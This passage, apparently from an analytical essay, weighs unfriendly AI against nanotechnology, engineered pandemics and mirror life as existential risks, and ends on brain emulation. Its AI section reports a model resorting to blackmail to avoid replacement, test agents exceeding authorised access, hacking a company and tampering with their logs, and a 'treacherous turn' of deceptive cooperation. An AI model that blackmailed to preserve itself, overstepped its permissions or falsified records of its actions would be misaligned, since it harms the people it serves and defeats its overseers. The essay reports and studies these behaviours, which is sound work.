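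Yudkowsky conceded that if intelligence did not jump sharply, it should be possible to switch to a strategy of making most AIs Friendly and relying on them to restrain the rest. Laws might then require developers to publish their safety methods or penalise those whose AIs did damage. The strategy fails if a single defector can cause a global catastrophe. Having many AIs does not guarantee safety either, because together they might defeat people in a war, or come to control the economy while pursuing goals that people find worthless.

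If one AI can overpower all opposition, somebody has to get Friendliness right on the first try. Yudkowsky concluded that a safety method must not assume that programmers can monitor the AI against its will, rewrite it, threaten it with force, or even keep control of the button that delivers its rewards. He preferred to plan for this extreme case because a method that works on a fast-growing AI would also work on a slower one, while a method that works only on slow-growing AI might fail without warning on a fast one.

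He considered and rejected the idea of building AIs that choose never to exceed a fixed level of ability, because someone would eventually build a stronger one unless those AIs could prevent it. He compared this to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs must eventually turn up.

### How AI differs from other dangerous technologies

An engineered virus can mutate, and selection will favour strains that escape a vaccine, but the virus cannot anticipate countermeasures. An unfriendly AI could read about a countermeasure, predict how people would use it and prepare a response before they began. Yudkowsky wrote that "No system is secure that searches for ways to defeat its own security." He therefore thought the only dependable protection was an AI with no wish to do harm, and regarded every other defence as secondary.

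Yudkowsky also thought people underestimate a hostile AI because they compare it to the wrong thing. Most imagine a brilliant person, who might make money on the stock market or lead a political party, and such an AI would be no worse than a hostile human genius. A second comparison is with a civilisation centuries ahead of ours. He thought the closest comparison was with another species. A wolf cannot understand how a gun works, or what sort of power allows people to make one. This comparison makes the danger vivid but gives no way to estimate what an AI could do, and someone who relies on it can answer any practical objection by saying that the AI would think of something.

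AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how easily its materials can be controlled. Governments try to limit nuclear weapons by guarding plutonium and enriched uranium, but computers are everywhere. In 2008 Yudkowsky believed that dangerous AI didn't exist only because nobody knew how to build it. He asked readers to imagine that small amounts of enriched uranium had powered the world's cars and ships before anyone thought of the chain reaction.

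One part of that comparison is now out of date. Companies in 2026 train their best systems in enormous data centres, the kind of large, visible installation he thought AI would not need. Chan and colleagues accordingly recommend closer oversight of data centres that run automated AI research. He might be right again if systems with the same abilities later ran on ordinary machines.

The most important difference between the threats is that AI could obtain the other technologies. A superintelligence might both invent nanotechnology and design a plague, whereas neither a plague nor a swarm of replicators could create the other. Forethought expects that AI that speeds up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, including new weapons of mass destruction. The same ability could also be a reason for hope. In 2001 Yudkowsky described AI as the only such technology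 that people could give a conscience, and imagined a Friendly AI that worked enthusiastically on defences against nanotechnology and refused to design weapons.

### Protein design as a route to nanotechnology

An AI running on a computer needs a physical means of affecting the world. Yudkowsky calculated that the laws of physics would allow a brain to run at a million times the speed of ours, as Vinge had imagined. He asked readers to imagine a human civilisation locked in a box and able to affect the world only through arms that moved at a few microns per second. Its members would devote themselves to building faster arms. He thought molecular nanotechnology was the obvious choice for an AI in that position, since molecular machines might perform over a million operations per second and build more of themselves out of plentiful atoms.

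Yudkowsky believed that proteins would give an AI its first step toward nanotechnology. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories already made DNA and proteins to order. In 2001 he claimed that the intelligence to solve the protein-folding problem "suffices" for nanotechnology, once the laboratories had delivered the order.

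In the fuller version in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, an AI would design proteins that worked together as a crude molecular machine, order them from commercial laboratories and persuade or deceive a person into combining them. Each machine would help build a better one until the AI had full nanotechnology, perhaps a week after it had solved protein folding. Yudkowsky presented this as one path he could imagine, and a mind with 19,500 years of thinking time in that week might find a better one.

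Ordinary researchers have since made great progress in protein science. *Lessons from DeepMind's breakthrough in protein-folding A.I* (Kahn, December 2020) reported that the company DeepMind had used AI to predict protein structures to within the width of an atom. Protein design advanced too, and half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer. The other half went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind for predicting the structures of existing proteins.

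No molecular nanotechnology followed, which counts heavily against the 2001 claim. A narrow AI that was not superintelligent could predict how most proteins fold, but this did not shorten the remaining steps to nanotechnology. The 2008 version holds up better because its first step was more demanding. It required proteins that would "fill specific functional roles in a complex chemical interaction", and a designer cannot tell from the shape of each part alone how a machine made of many parts will behave.

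The one-week timeline is the least believable part of the scenario. Yudkowsky mentioned laboratories that boasted of delivery in 72 hours, which allows two rounds of trial and error in seven days. An AI that needed twenty rounds, because its designs kept running into chemistry that nobody had measured, would take two months however fast it thought. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that even a broadly superhuman AI may not speed up technological progress in general very much if running experiments and obtaining specialised materials take time.

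But two months is still a hard takeoff by most definitions, and the wider argument does not depend on proteins. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that an AI far beyond human intelligence would probably not need new material powers to be enormously powerful. Without such powers, though, the AI would have to act through computers and people for much longer, and people would have more opportunities to notice.

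### Evidence from systems of 2025 and 2026

For most of this view's history, its supporters had no machines to examine. That changed when companies began to publish system cards, which are reports on how a new model behaved in tests. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 describes an exercise in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model discovered that the company planned to replace it and came across compromising information about the engineer in charge. Even when the testers stated that the replacement would share its values, the model attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs.

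Anthropic built the exercise so that the model could either use blackmail or accept its replacement, and reported that the model preferred milder options, such as pleading with decision-makers, when it had them. The model may also have treated the situation as a story and continued it in the obvious way. The exercise shows that a model can reason from a goal to its own preservation, as the argument predicts, but not how often a model would do so in ordinary use.

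By 2026, some evidence came from outside staged exercises. Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Their report draws partly on both companies' system cards. They add that recent generations have become harder to oversee, citing OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra.

The most serious incident they describe took place in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of roughly 1,200 internal agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, which were meant to work in isolation from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, obtained internet access without authorisation, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

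This fits the argument uncomfortably well. Nobody had given the agents a hostile goal, but while completing tests they acquired access and information without authorisation and tried to alter the evidence that people would need to correct them.

But the agents were taking a hacking test, so their hacking is less surprising than it would be if they had been answering customers' letters. Their task was also narrow and short. Overstepping limits during one test is very different from pursuing a single purpose for years and through many redesigns, as a superintelligence does in the argument. The results are evidence that developers often don't get the behaviour they intend, but they are little help in judging whether a much more capable system would have settled goals at all.

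Chan and colleagues also cite a report by Anthropic on three real-world incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations, and another by the UK's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing. These cases make it hard to blame the problem solely on carelessness at OpenAI, though they too come from tests of hacking, where developers deliberately let a system behave aggressively.

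### Whether training might produce good goals after all

Many researchers think the argument fails at the step about goals. Its defenders often reason that harmful goals vastly outnumber harmless ones, so training will probably produce a harmful one. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks fail on new examples, because the ways to fit the training examples and then fail on new ones vastly outnumber the ways to succeed. Neural networks regularly succeed, so training evidently favours some solutions over others, and we cannot tell which by counting the possibilities.

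Language models further support the objection. In the old examples, a machine takes an instruction literally and doesn't know what people would mind. A present-day model learns from an immense amount of human writing and can easily explain why nobody who asks for a proof wants the solar system turned into a computer. Yudkowsky himself observed in 2001 that everyone who hears this example recognises the outcome as unfriendly, and he allowed that an AI that fully shared the complexity behind that judgement might not need any special restrictions.

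Defenders of the argument reply that an AI may understand what people want without having the same goals. They also reply to Belrose and Pope that neural networks succeed on new examples that resemble their training examples, but a superintelligence would have options unlike anything in its training, such as taking control of its own rewards. It would first encounter these options when it was already too powerful to correct. This would be a larger version of the technical failure Yudkowsky described.

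The objection seriously weakens any claim that harmful goals are almost certain. Training has produced models that are helpful most of the time, which would be surprising if the goals it produced were random. But misreported work and hidden traces show that training does not reliably produce honest models either. The dispute depends on how goals carry over to situations that nobody can yet test, and neither side has direct evidence about that.

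### Whether failures would show in time

The philosopher Colin Allen raised a different objection in a reply printed with *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that engineers modify what they already have, through cycles of testing and refinement, rather than calculating a finished design from a specification. Allen complained that Yudkowsky had invited readers to "flash forward" to a superhuman AI without giving any clue how it would come about. He thought the risks might be quite different if it developed out of self-driving cars rather than military robots.

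Events since then partly support Allen's view. Developers have discovered cheating, deception and unauthorised hacking in systems far too weak to defeat humanity, and can study those failures before building stronger ones. In September 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research described an attempt to train such behaviour away. Across a range of tests, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model secretly broke rules fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

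Defenders of the argument answer that a capable AI would have reason to behave well while it was weak. In the calculation above, the machine cooperates unless its chance of escape is higher than one in eight. Bostrom calls the switch from cooperating to resisting a "treacherous turn". If it can happen, years of good behaviour are poor evidence of good goals, and a developer who punishes every visible failure may be teaching the AI to hide its failures. OpenAI and Apollo met a mild version of this problem. After the training, the model recognised more often that it was being tested, and they could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

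Yet an AI would have to be very good at deception before anyone caught it trying. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to cover their tracks, but investigators reconstructed what they had done. The first systems that try to conceal their goals will probably be clumsy too. Developers might have years between the first clumsy attempt and the first skilful one in a slow takeoff, but only days in a hard takeoff.

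Chan and colleagues mention that the interval could be longer if AI became superhuman in narrow fields, such as mathematics or hacking, long before it became superhuman in general, or if it sped up safety research along with everything else. Speeding up safety research this way would require people to trust AI systems to check other AI systems, and nobody yet knows how to make those checks reliable.

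## The view that nanotechnology or biotechnology could strike first

The argument about unfriendly AI depends on somebody building a superintelligence, and civilisation might not last that long. A pathogen or nanomachine that did nothing but copy itself could kill enough people to end work on AI, or could leave the survivors unable to do that work carefully. Someone who ranks nanotechnology or biotechnology first only has to believe that such a disaster could come before superintelligence, and doesn't need a view about the goals of machines.

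In the strongest version of this argument, making a thing that copies itself is probably easier than making a mind that can outthink humanity, since bacteria already copy themselves and no such mind exists. Many people could try it, and one success may be enough. Because the damage grows by doubling, anyone who waits to see it before acting will have very little time left.

### Self-replication as the common danger

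In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", molecular machines that would build products, including more assemblers, by placing molecules precisely. Most of the book is hopeful about cheap goods and better medicine, but Drexler also warned about replicators, which are things that copy themselves using material from their surroundings. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells might crowd out real ones and cover the land with inedible foliage. Hardy artificial "bacteria" might spread on the wind and reduce the biosphere to dust within days.

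People interested in nanotechnology called this the "grey goo" problem. Drexler explained that the replicators need not be grey or gooey. The name was meant to suggest that something could replace all life on Earth without being more valuable than a weed.

The warning reached a much larger audience through Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a single self-copying machine can become many. He also feared intelligent robots.

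Joy also worried about who would have access to the new technologies. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and the older chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to be large. Joy thought the new technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, and called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". His fear about genetic engineering came from *The White Plague*, a novel by Frank Herbert in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a plague that kills selectively. Joy remarked that the world was lucky Theodore Kaczynski, the American who killed three people with home-made bombs, had been a mathematician. He concluded that people should give up the most dangerous lines of research.

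Joy's forecast about nanotechnology was wrong. Physicists had persuaded him around 1990 that it might never work, or at least not soon, but he changed his mind in 1999 when a colleague told him that molecular electronics had become practical. He then thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years. More than twenty-six years later, nobody has made that breakthrough. Joy did give a reason not to take too much comfort from such delays. The last step to a working replicator might be small and sudden, unlike the last step to the atomic bomb, which took an enormous project. A field could therefore look decades from danger until shortly before it became dangerous.

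### The arithmetic of doubling

Drexler's illustration, which Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, begins with one replicator in a bottle of chemicals. It takes 1,000 seconds to build a copy of itself. Because every copy also builds copies, the number doubles 36 times in ten hours and reaches more than 68 billion, whereas the original working alone would make 36 copies in that time.

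The same reasoning works for mass. If a starting mass *m* doubles until it reaches *M*, the number of doublings is

*n* = log₂(*M*/*m*),

and the time needed is *n* multiplied by the doubling time. Take one gram of replicators made mostly of carbon, and let them consume every living thing. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, estimated that the world's living matter weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms and that the carbon in it could supply about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of replicators. Getting there from one gram takes 60 doublings. At 1,000 seconds each, that is less than 17 hours. At one day each, it is two months.

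The starting mass makes little difference. Starting with a tonne instead of a gram, a million times as much, saves only 20 of the 60 doublings. Errors in the final mass matter even less. More recent estimates of the carbon in living things are about half the one Freitas used, and correcting for this removes one doubling.

The doubling time and how early somebody notices the replicators both matter a great deal. Half of the destruction happens in the last doubling. Ten doublings before the end, the replicators have only about a thousandth of their final mass, and most people might never have seen any. In the 17-hour version, those last ten doublings take less than three hours.

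This calculation assumes that nothing slows the replicators before they run out of food. Drexler's bottle would have run dry long before the end of the first day. Whether grey goo could destroy the biosphere in hours depends on what would run short first.

### Energy, waste heat and detection

Freitas, then at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to answer this in the month that Joy's essay appeared. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, began with the most alarming assumptions he could defend about "ecophagy", the eating of the environment. The smallest plausible replicator would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If its descendants could use each part as soon as they had built it, and had food everywhere, one replicator could multiply to the mass of the biosphere in about two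 hours.

He then considered whether replicators could find enough energy and materials. They could not run on rock, which contains almost no usable energy. Its natural radioactivity gives off hundreds of billions of times less power per cubic metre than the available designs for nanomachines would need. Living matter contains both carbon and fuel, with about ten times as much chemical energy on each square metre of land as strong sunlight delivers there in a day, but neither the fuel nor the materials are in the ideal form. Some published designs use so much sulphur that collecting it might make a replicator take up to 41 times as long to copy itself.

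Distance would slow an accidental release more than an attack. Replicators drifting on the wind from a single laboratory would need about a month to reach the whole planet, however fast they multiplied. If an attacker released them at a million evenly spaced places, each group would need only about 40 minutes to cover the area around it.

The strictest limit is heat. Rearranging molecules gives off energy, and Freitas took 100 million joules for every kilogram of new replicators as a realistic figure for early designs. The planet can get rid of the extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more into space. If *E* is the heat released during the last doubling, *R* is the power that the Earth radiates at some chosen temperature and *S* is the power it receives from the sun, then the last doubling must take at least

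*t* = *E* / (*R* − *S*).

For the whole biosphere, *E* is about 5 × 10²³ joules. If the Earth's surface warms by 4°C, the difference between *R* and *S* is just under 10¹⁶ watts, roughly 500 times the power humanity uses. Dividing *E* by this difference gives about 20 months. Faster replicators could finish sooner, but only by heating the planet more. Even at the boiling point of water, where living things would boil before the replicators could reach them in solution, the last doubling would take about 12 days.

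The limit also takes effect early. In one of Freitas's examples, replicators that can copy themselves in 100 seconds warm the planet by nearly 20°C. They grow at full speed only until they reach about 0.001 per cent of the mass of all living things, and the remaining 17 doublings take seven months. Infrared satellites could detect the heat, and Freitas concluded that a vigilant world would have enough warning in every scenario he examined.

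The 20-month estimate is a strong answer to the fear that the biosphere could be destroyed within hours, but it depends on how much energy the replicators need. Drexler had suggested that very efficient machines might in theory need only a thousandth as much, in which case the last doubling could take about a quarter of an hour without generating enough heat to boil anything. Freitas replied that nobody had a design that came close to that efficiency, and that replicators able to digest every kind of living tissue would probably waste energy.

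The 20 months is the time needed to consume the whole biosphere, and people would starve long before then. Crops are only about a fiftieth of the world's living matter so, by simple proportion, replicators could consume that much in about 12 days with the same amount of heating. Freitas thought the highest near-term risk might come from fairly simple machines that lived on one uniform material, mainly tyre rubber or the tar in asphalt. Losing the world's roads would badly damage any civilisation that depends on lorries for its food, though it would not end life on Earth.

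Freitas's calculations for "grey dust" show how much defence depends on preparation. These airborne replicators would take carbon from the atmosphere and energy from sunlight until they blotted out the sun. Under his assumptions, they would block 1 per cent of sunlight in a little under two days, enough for ordinary instruments to detect, and nearly all of it about three and a half hours later. Better dust monitors might detect the replicators much sooner. He proposed cleaning the air with a fine net, carried up in sections by machines that could not copy themselves. Launching 88 kilograms of these machines from each of a million sites could sweep the whole atmosphere in a day.

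So his optimism assumes that the defenders have already deployed nanotechnology as good as the attacker's around the world. Drexler had proposed a similar "active shield" in 1986, a sort of immune system for the biosphere. Joy objected that an immune system can attack the body it protects, and that a shield strong enough to stop replicators would be about as dangerous as the replicators. Freitas and Merkle thought that countermeasures were feasible but would take significant effort. An attacker needs to build only a few machines in secret, while the defenders have to cover the whole planet. The most dangerous period would then be between the first capable replicator and the first working defence.

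Freitas's work seriously weakens one part of the original warning, Joy's claim that grey goo could begin with a simple laboratory accident. Freitas argued that a machine able to live on every kind of natural food was very unlikely to appear by chance. It would need a long, deliberate design effort, or perhaps experiments meant to evolve artificial life. If he was right, the people to worry about are those who would build such a machine on purpose. He wanted an immediate international moratorium on experiments with foraging replicators built from non-biological hardware.

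### Nanofactories, weapons and arms races

Drexler came to agree that grey goo had attracted too much attention. In 2004, he and the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix published the paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which argued that useful molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. They described a nanofactory, a fixed machine in which large numbers of specialised devices each perform one step, as on an assembly line. It would run on purified chemicals that people supplied. The devices inside could not move about, feed on natural materials or evolve. A device that broke loose could do no more on its own than a loose part from a car engine.

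A machine that can survive outdoors must find its own food, process whatever it finds, carry its own instructions and protect itself from weather and microbes. None of these abilities helps it make products, so a manufacturer has good reason to leave them out. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that someone could use advanced nanotechnology to build a dangerous replicator, though with great difficulty and little incentive, and they thought governments should forbid it. Their argument is convincing for companies and armies, but less so for a person who wants to destroy everything. The usual incentives don't apply to such a person, though building the replicator would still be difficult.

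They thought the more serious danger was that nanofactories would make weapons. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, written for a general audience the same year, Drexler (2004) complained that fear of runaway machines had hampered rational debate and diverted attention from issues such as strategic competition.

The owners of a nanofactory could use it to make another nanofactory. If each factory took a day to make another, one would become more than a million in 20 days, provided the owners could supply enough material and power. A rival country that started ten days later would have about a thousandth as many factories until the leader ran short of material or power. In the nuclear arms race, by contrast, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did, when the United States had fewer than 200.

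A small lead could therefore make one country far stronger than its rivals. The leading country might be tempted to disarm the others while it could, and a country that was behind might attack before the gap widened. Inspection would also be difficult, because a software change could switch a nanofactory from making medical equipment to making weapons within a day.

Governments in this scenario would act from ordinary fear of one another, as they did in 1914, so it has the advantage of not requiring anybody to want the end of the world. But it probably exaggerates the speed, because a million factories can only make what somebody has designed and tested, and weapons that nobody has used before tend to have faults. The leader's rivals would also still have their nuclear weapons. A lead of ten days might not be enough to neutralise those, and trying could start a nuclear war even if no nanoweapon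 worked.

### Where molecular manufacturing stands

All of this assumes that molecular manufacturing is possible, which chemists have disputed for decades. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, published the best-known objection in 2001. He argued that an assembler would have to control many atoms at once around the site of a reaction, and that its "fingers", themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would often cling to the finger that held it. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, and the molecules would then react. He pointed to the ribosome, the part of a living cell that makes proteins, as proof that molecular machines can build other molecular machines from instructions.

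The ribosome is not enough to prove Drexler's case, because it works in water with a small set of prepared parts and makes soft products. Smalley replied that this kind of chemistry could never produce the steel-like or diamond-like machines Drexler had described. No experiment has settled the question, since laboratories cannot yet build a diamond-like structure one molecule at a time on any useful scale.

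Since 1989, researchers have been able to push single atoms into place with the tip of a microscope, and a few companies, such as CBN Nano Technologies in Canada, have worked on building larger structures this way. The method is precise but extremely slow. Other researchers make machines from DNA. In 2023 a group at New York University reported tiny DNA devices that could assemble copies of themselves. The devices could do this only while people supplied prepared strands and kept changing the temperature and light, so they are further from grey goo than any bacterium is.

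As of late 2026, nobody has publicly demonstrated a nanofactory or an assembler that could build a copy of itself from simple chemicals. At their present pace, human researchers seem unlikely to build either before AI has changed much else, so the claim that nanotechnology will strike first is much weaker than it was in 2000.

### Engineered pandemics

Viruses and bacteria already copy themselves, and laboratories in many countries already alter them, so biotechnology does not depend on the invention of an assembler. For this reason it has become the more serious half of Joy's warning, although he gave it much less space than nanotechnology.

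The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century, and the 1918 influenza killed perhaps 50 million people worldwide. Civilisation survived both. But natural selection favours diseases that spread, whether or not they kill, so the worst past plague need not be the worst possible. Someone designing a disease to kill people would not be under the same pressures.

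Infections double as replicators do. If the number of cases doubled every four days, a single case could become eight billion after 33 doublings, or about four and a half months. In reality the doubling would slow down long before that, because infected people would increasingly meet others who had already had the disease. A standard equation from epidemiology gives the share of a population, *z*, that eventually catches an infection if nobody does anything to prevent it:

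*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*),

where *R* is the number of people whom each case infects at the start. If *R* is 3, *z* comes to about 0.94. Roughly 6 per cent of people, nearly 500 million, would escape infection even in a world that took no precautions. More would escape in the real world, since people live in separate places and frightened people avoid one another.

This makes it very hard for a disease that spreads only between people to kill everyone, but such a disease could prevent a safe transition without doing so. Power stations, hospitals and ports depend on specialists. If a large share of them died or refused to come to work within a few months, many people would die of hunger and untreated illness, and the survivors might not be able to rebuild.

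The evidence is mixed on Joy's claim that knowledge alone would be enough. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill on a large scale. Its attempted biological attacks failed, and it turned to nerve gas, killing 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory that studied the disease. These cases suggest that the need for practical skill, which people mostly acquire by working beside experts, has been a barrier. It might not last, particularly if AI could supply the missing expertise.

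States have had less difficulty with biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning them, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from one of its sites in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people nearby. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, but a leak of something that does might have caused a pandemic. A government laboratory with a broken filter may be at least as dangerous as the lone fanatics Joy concentrated on.

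Governments took some precautions in May 2025. President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for what his order called dangerous gain-of-function research, which could make pathogens more harmful, until officials had written a new policy. The member states of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement on preparing for outbreaks and sharing vaccines and other supplies. The agreement is mainly about responding to pandemics, so it would help against a natural or engineered disease but does little to stop anyone from engineering one.

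### Mirror life

An ordinary pandemic is limited by the number of people it can infect, but mirror bacteria might not be. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are reflections of each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life uses the same form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would be an artificial organism with all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, and no natural process is likely to, because an ordinary organism would have to reverse all its molecules at once.

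In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues warned that nobody should build mirror organisms unless strong new evidence showed them to be safe. The 38 signatories included two Nobel laureates, and some had spent years working towards the technology themselves. Two of the signatories later wrote in Think Global Health that they thought mirror bacteria might be possible within 10 to 30 years. Scientists rarely argue against their own line of research, and these scientists had little to gain from doing so.

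Their reasoning starts with the immune system, much of which depends on molecules fitting together. Its molecules recognise the shapes of a microbe's molecules, and its enzymes cut up the microbe's proteins so that other cells can respond to them. Many of these steps could fail against a mirror bacterium, because its molecules would be mirror images of the ordinary ones. The bacterium might then multiply in people, animals or plants with little resistance. Laboratory work on single molecules supports this part of the argument, showing that mirror-image proteins resist the enzymes that break down ordinary ones and tend to provoke weak antibody responses.

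The same mismatch could protect mirror bacteria outside the body. In soil and water, viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria help keep their numbers down. The viruses could not reproduce in a mirror cell, because they need the cell's machinery to read their genes, and the microbes might not be able to digest a mirror cell. The bacteria could then persist in the environment and keep infecting new hosts of many species. Keeping people apart would not end such an epidemic, and it would not die out once most people had caught it.

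A mirror bacterium comes closer than anything else now under discussion to Drexler's tough artificial "bacteria" that outcompete the real ones. Freitas's limits would be little help against it. His replicators would be detectable by their heat because they rebuild the biosphere into diamond so quickly, but a mirror bacterium would grow no faster than bacteria usually do and would give off no unusual heat. It could do immense harm while consuming only a tiny part of the biosphere.

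One doubt about the scenario is that mirror bacteria might starve, since most of the food around them would have the wrong handedness. Adamala and her colleagues answered that some nutrients are the same in both forms, so a mirror bacterium might still find enough. Another doubt is that a mirror bacterium would be poor at invading a healthy body. Successful germs have usually evolved special means of invading their hosts, and a mirror bacterium would have none that worked on ordinary cells. But bacteria enter people through cuts and damaged lungs all the time, and most do no harm only because the immune system deals with them.

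Neither side can test its view directly without making the organism. The signatories have shown that several defences would probably fail, but not that all of them would, and mirror bacteria could cause a global catastrophe only if they grew and spread well and were also hard to kill. The argument for not building them is still strong. Most of the hoped-for benefits, such as medicines that last longer in the body, come from mirror-image molecules that chemists can make without any mirror organism.

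Much of the disagreement since then has been about how close researchers should come to making a living mirror-image cell. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that the distant prospect of mirror-image organisms is no reason to halt work on mirror-image molecules. The other side worries that each useful step leaves less to do for anyone who wants to make such an organism. Researchers met in Paris and Manchester that year and discussed where the work should stop.

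In 2025, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee also recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, though the recommendation does not bind any government. In its January 2026 Doomsday Clock statement, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* listed mirror life among the dangers and noted that countries had no coordinated plan for it. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids biological weapons of any origin, so it covers a mirror bacterium made as a weapon, but it does not forbid one made out of curiosity.

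Mirror life is unlikely to strike first if superintelligence arrives in the next few years, because the signatories estimate that mirror life is at least a decade away. If AI progress stalls, it becomes more likely to come first. An engineered version of an ordinary disease could come much sooner, because it would start from existing pathogens.

### Whether either technology could produce a takeoff

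Replicating does not make grey goo, engineered diseases or mirror bacteria more intelligent, so they could only prevent a takeoff or make a later one less safe. A pandemic might kill or scatter the people who check AI systems while leaving the data centres intact, and a frightened government might then hand decisions to AI systems it would not have trusted in normal times.

Nanofactories are different because they could make computers. Joy expected that by 2030 molecular electronics would provide machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough for intelligent robots. If a nanofactory could build another in a day and both could make chips, expanding chip production might go from the slowest of Forethought's feedback loops to one of the fastest. Nanotechnology could then turn a soft takeoff into a hard one, though it would be the AI running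 on the new computers that became more intelligent. An arms race in nanoweapons could also push governments to rush AI development, since a better AI could design better weapons.

Biotechnology could raise intelligence directly only by changing human brains. Some people who fear unfriendly AI do not see this as a threat and would like it to come first.

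## The view that human minds are the safer route

People who want enhanced or copied humans to come first are trying to avoid the hardest part of the AI problem, which is that nobody knows how to write down what people value or how to check that a trained machine values it. A human already has human values, so copying or improving a person's brain might preserve those values without anyone having to define them.

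People also have long practice at judging one another. Employers, voters and courts often judge badly, but they have some idea of how to recognize ambition, cruelty and dishonesty, whereas an AI may have faults that nobody has seen before. If a human superintelligence turned out badly, it would probably still want other people to exist. Rule by a tyrant would deprive humanity of a safe transition, but it might not be as permanent as extinction.

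The other argument for the human route is that it would be slow. Children take about twenty years to grow up and medical trials take years, so parents, regulators and rival countries would have time to see what was happening and object.

The two parts of this argument apply to different technologies. Brain emulation would copy a person's values, but an emulation runs on a computer and could be very fast. Genetic enhancement would keep the slow pace of biology, but it might come too late to matter. Some advocates see emulation only as a stage. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon said that emulation was not a stable resting point but might help people build safe AI. Under this plan, emulations of trustworthy people would do the safety research faster and in greater numbers.

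### How brain emulation would work

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, the standard description, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the processes inside a brain, from a simulation, which only has to reproduce the brain's outward behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, the model would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would remember the event or report that it had no such memory. The claim about values applies only to emulations. The diary model is an ordinary AI that writes like a particular person, and nobody would know what its goals were.

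Making an emulation takes three steps, and the first is scanning. Technicians would preserve a brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each one, which would destroy the brain. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, and experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford thought the scan would have to resolve details of about 5 nanometres within each slice.

The second step is to turn the images into a model. Software would trace every cell from slice to slice, find the synapses (the junctions where one cell signals to another), and estimate the strength of each. In the last step, a computer would repeatedly apply the rules for how neurons respond to inputs, while also simulating a body and some surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the body and surroundings to need only a tiny fraction of the computing power.

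To emulate a brain, researchers would need to know what its parts are and how each part behaves, but they would not need to understand how it produces thought, just as a printer can reproduce a book in a language he cannot read. This is why emulation appeals to people who doubt that anyone will ever specify human values correctly.

Brain emulation works only if small details can be ignored at some level, a condition Sandberg and Bostrom call "scale separation". An engineer can predict what a computer will calculate without following each electron, because the logic doesn't depend on such details. Turbulent fluids have no such level, so a model that leaves out the small eddies will get the large ones wrong. If brains are like turbulent fluids in this respect, emulating them is infeasible.

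Most of the workshop's experts thought an adequate level of detail lay somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the chemistry inside them. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a model of firing neurons would need about 10¹⁸ calculations a second to run at normal human speed. A model that included the electrical behaviour of each part of a cell would need about 10²², or 10,000 times as many. They concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of this century if the more detailed model was good enough.

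### How copies could cause a hard takeoff

Raising and training an engineer takes a quarter of a century, but an emulated engineer could be copied as a file. Each copy could also think faster than a human if the hardware allowed, and that hardware might already exist in data centres built for other purposes.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a November 2008 exchange in which Robin Hanson and Shulman argued about what would happen next. Shulman started from the day when an emulated engineer first costs less to run than a human engineer costs to hire. Before that day, a project might have a few thousand researchers, but afterwards only its supply of computers would limit the number.

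He described this with a simple model. Let *s* be the researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving emulation, *h* the amount of hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*,

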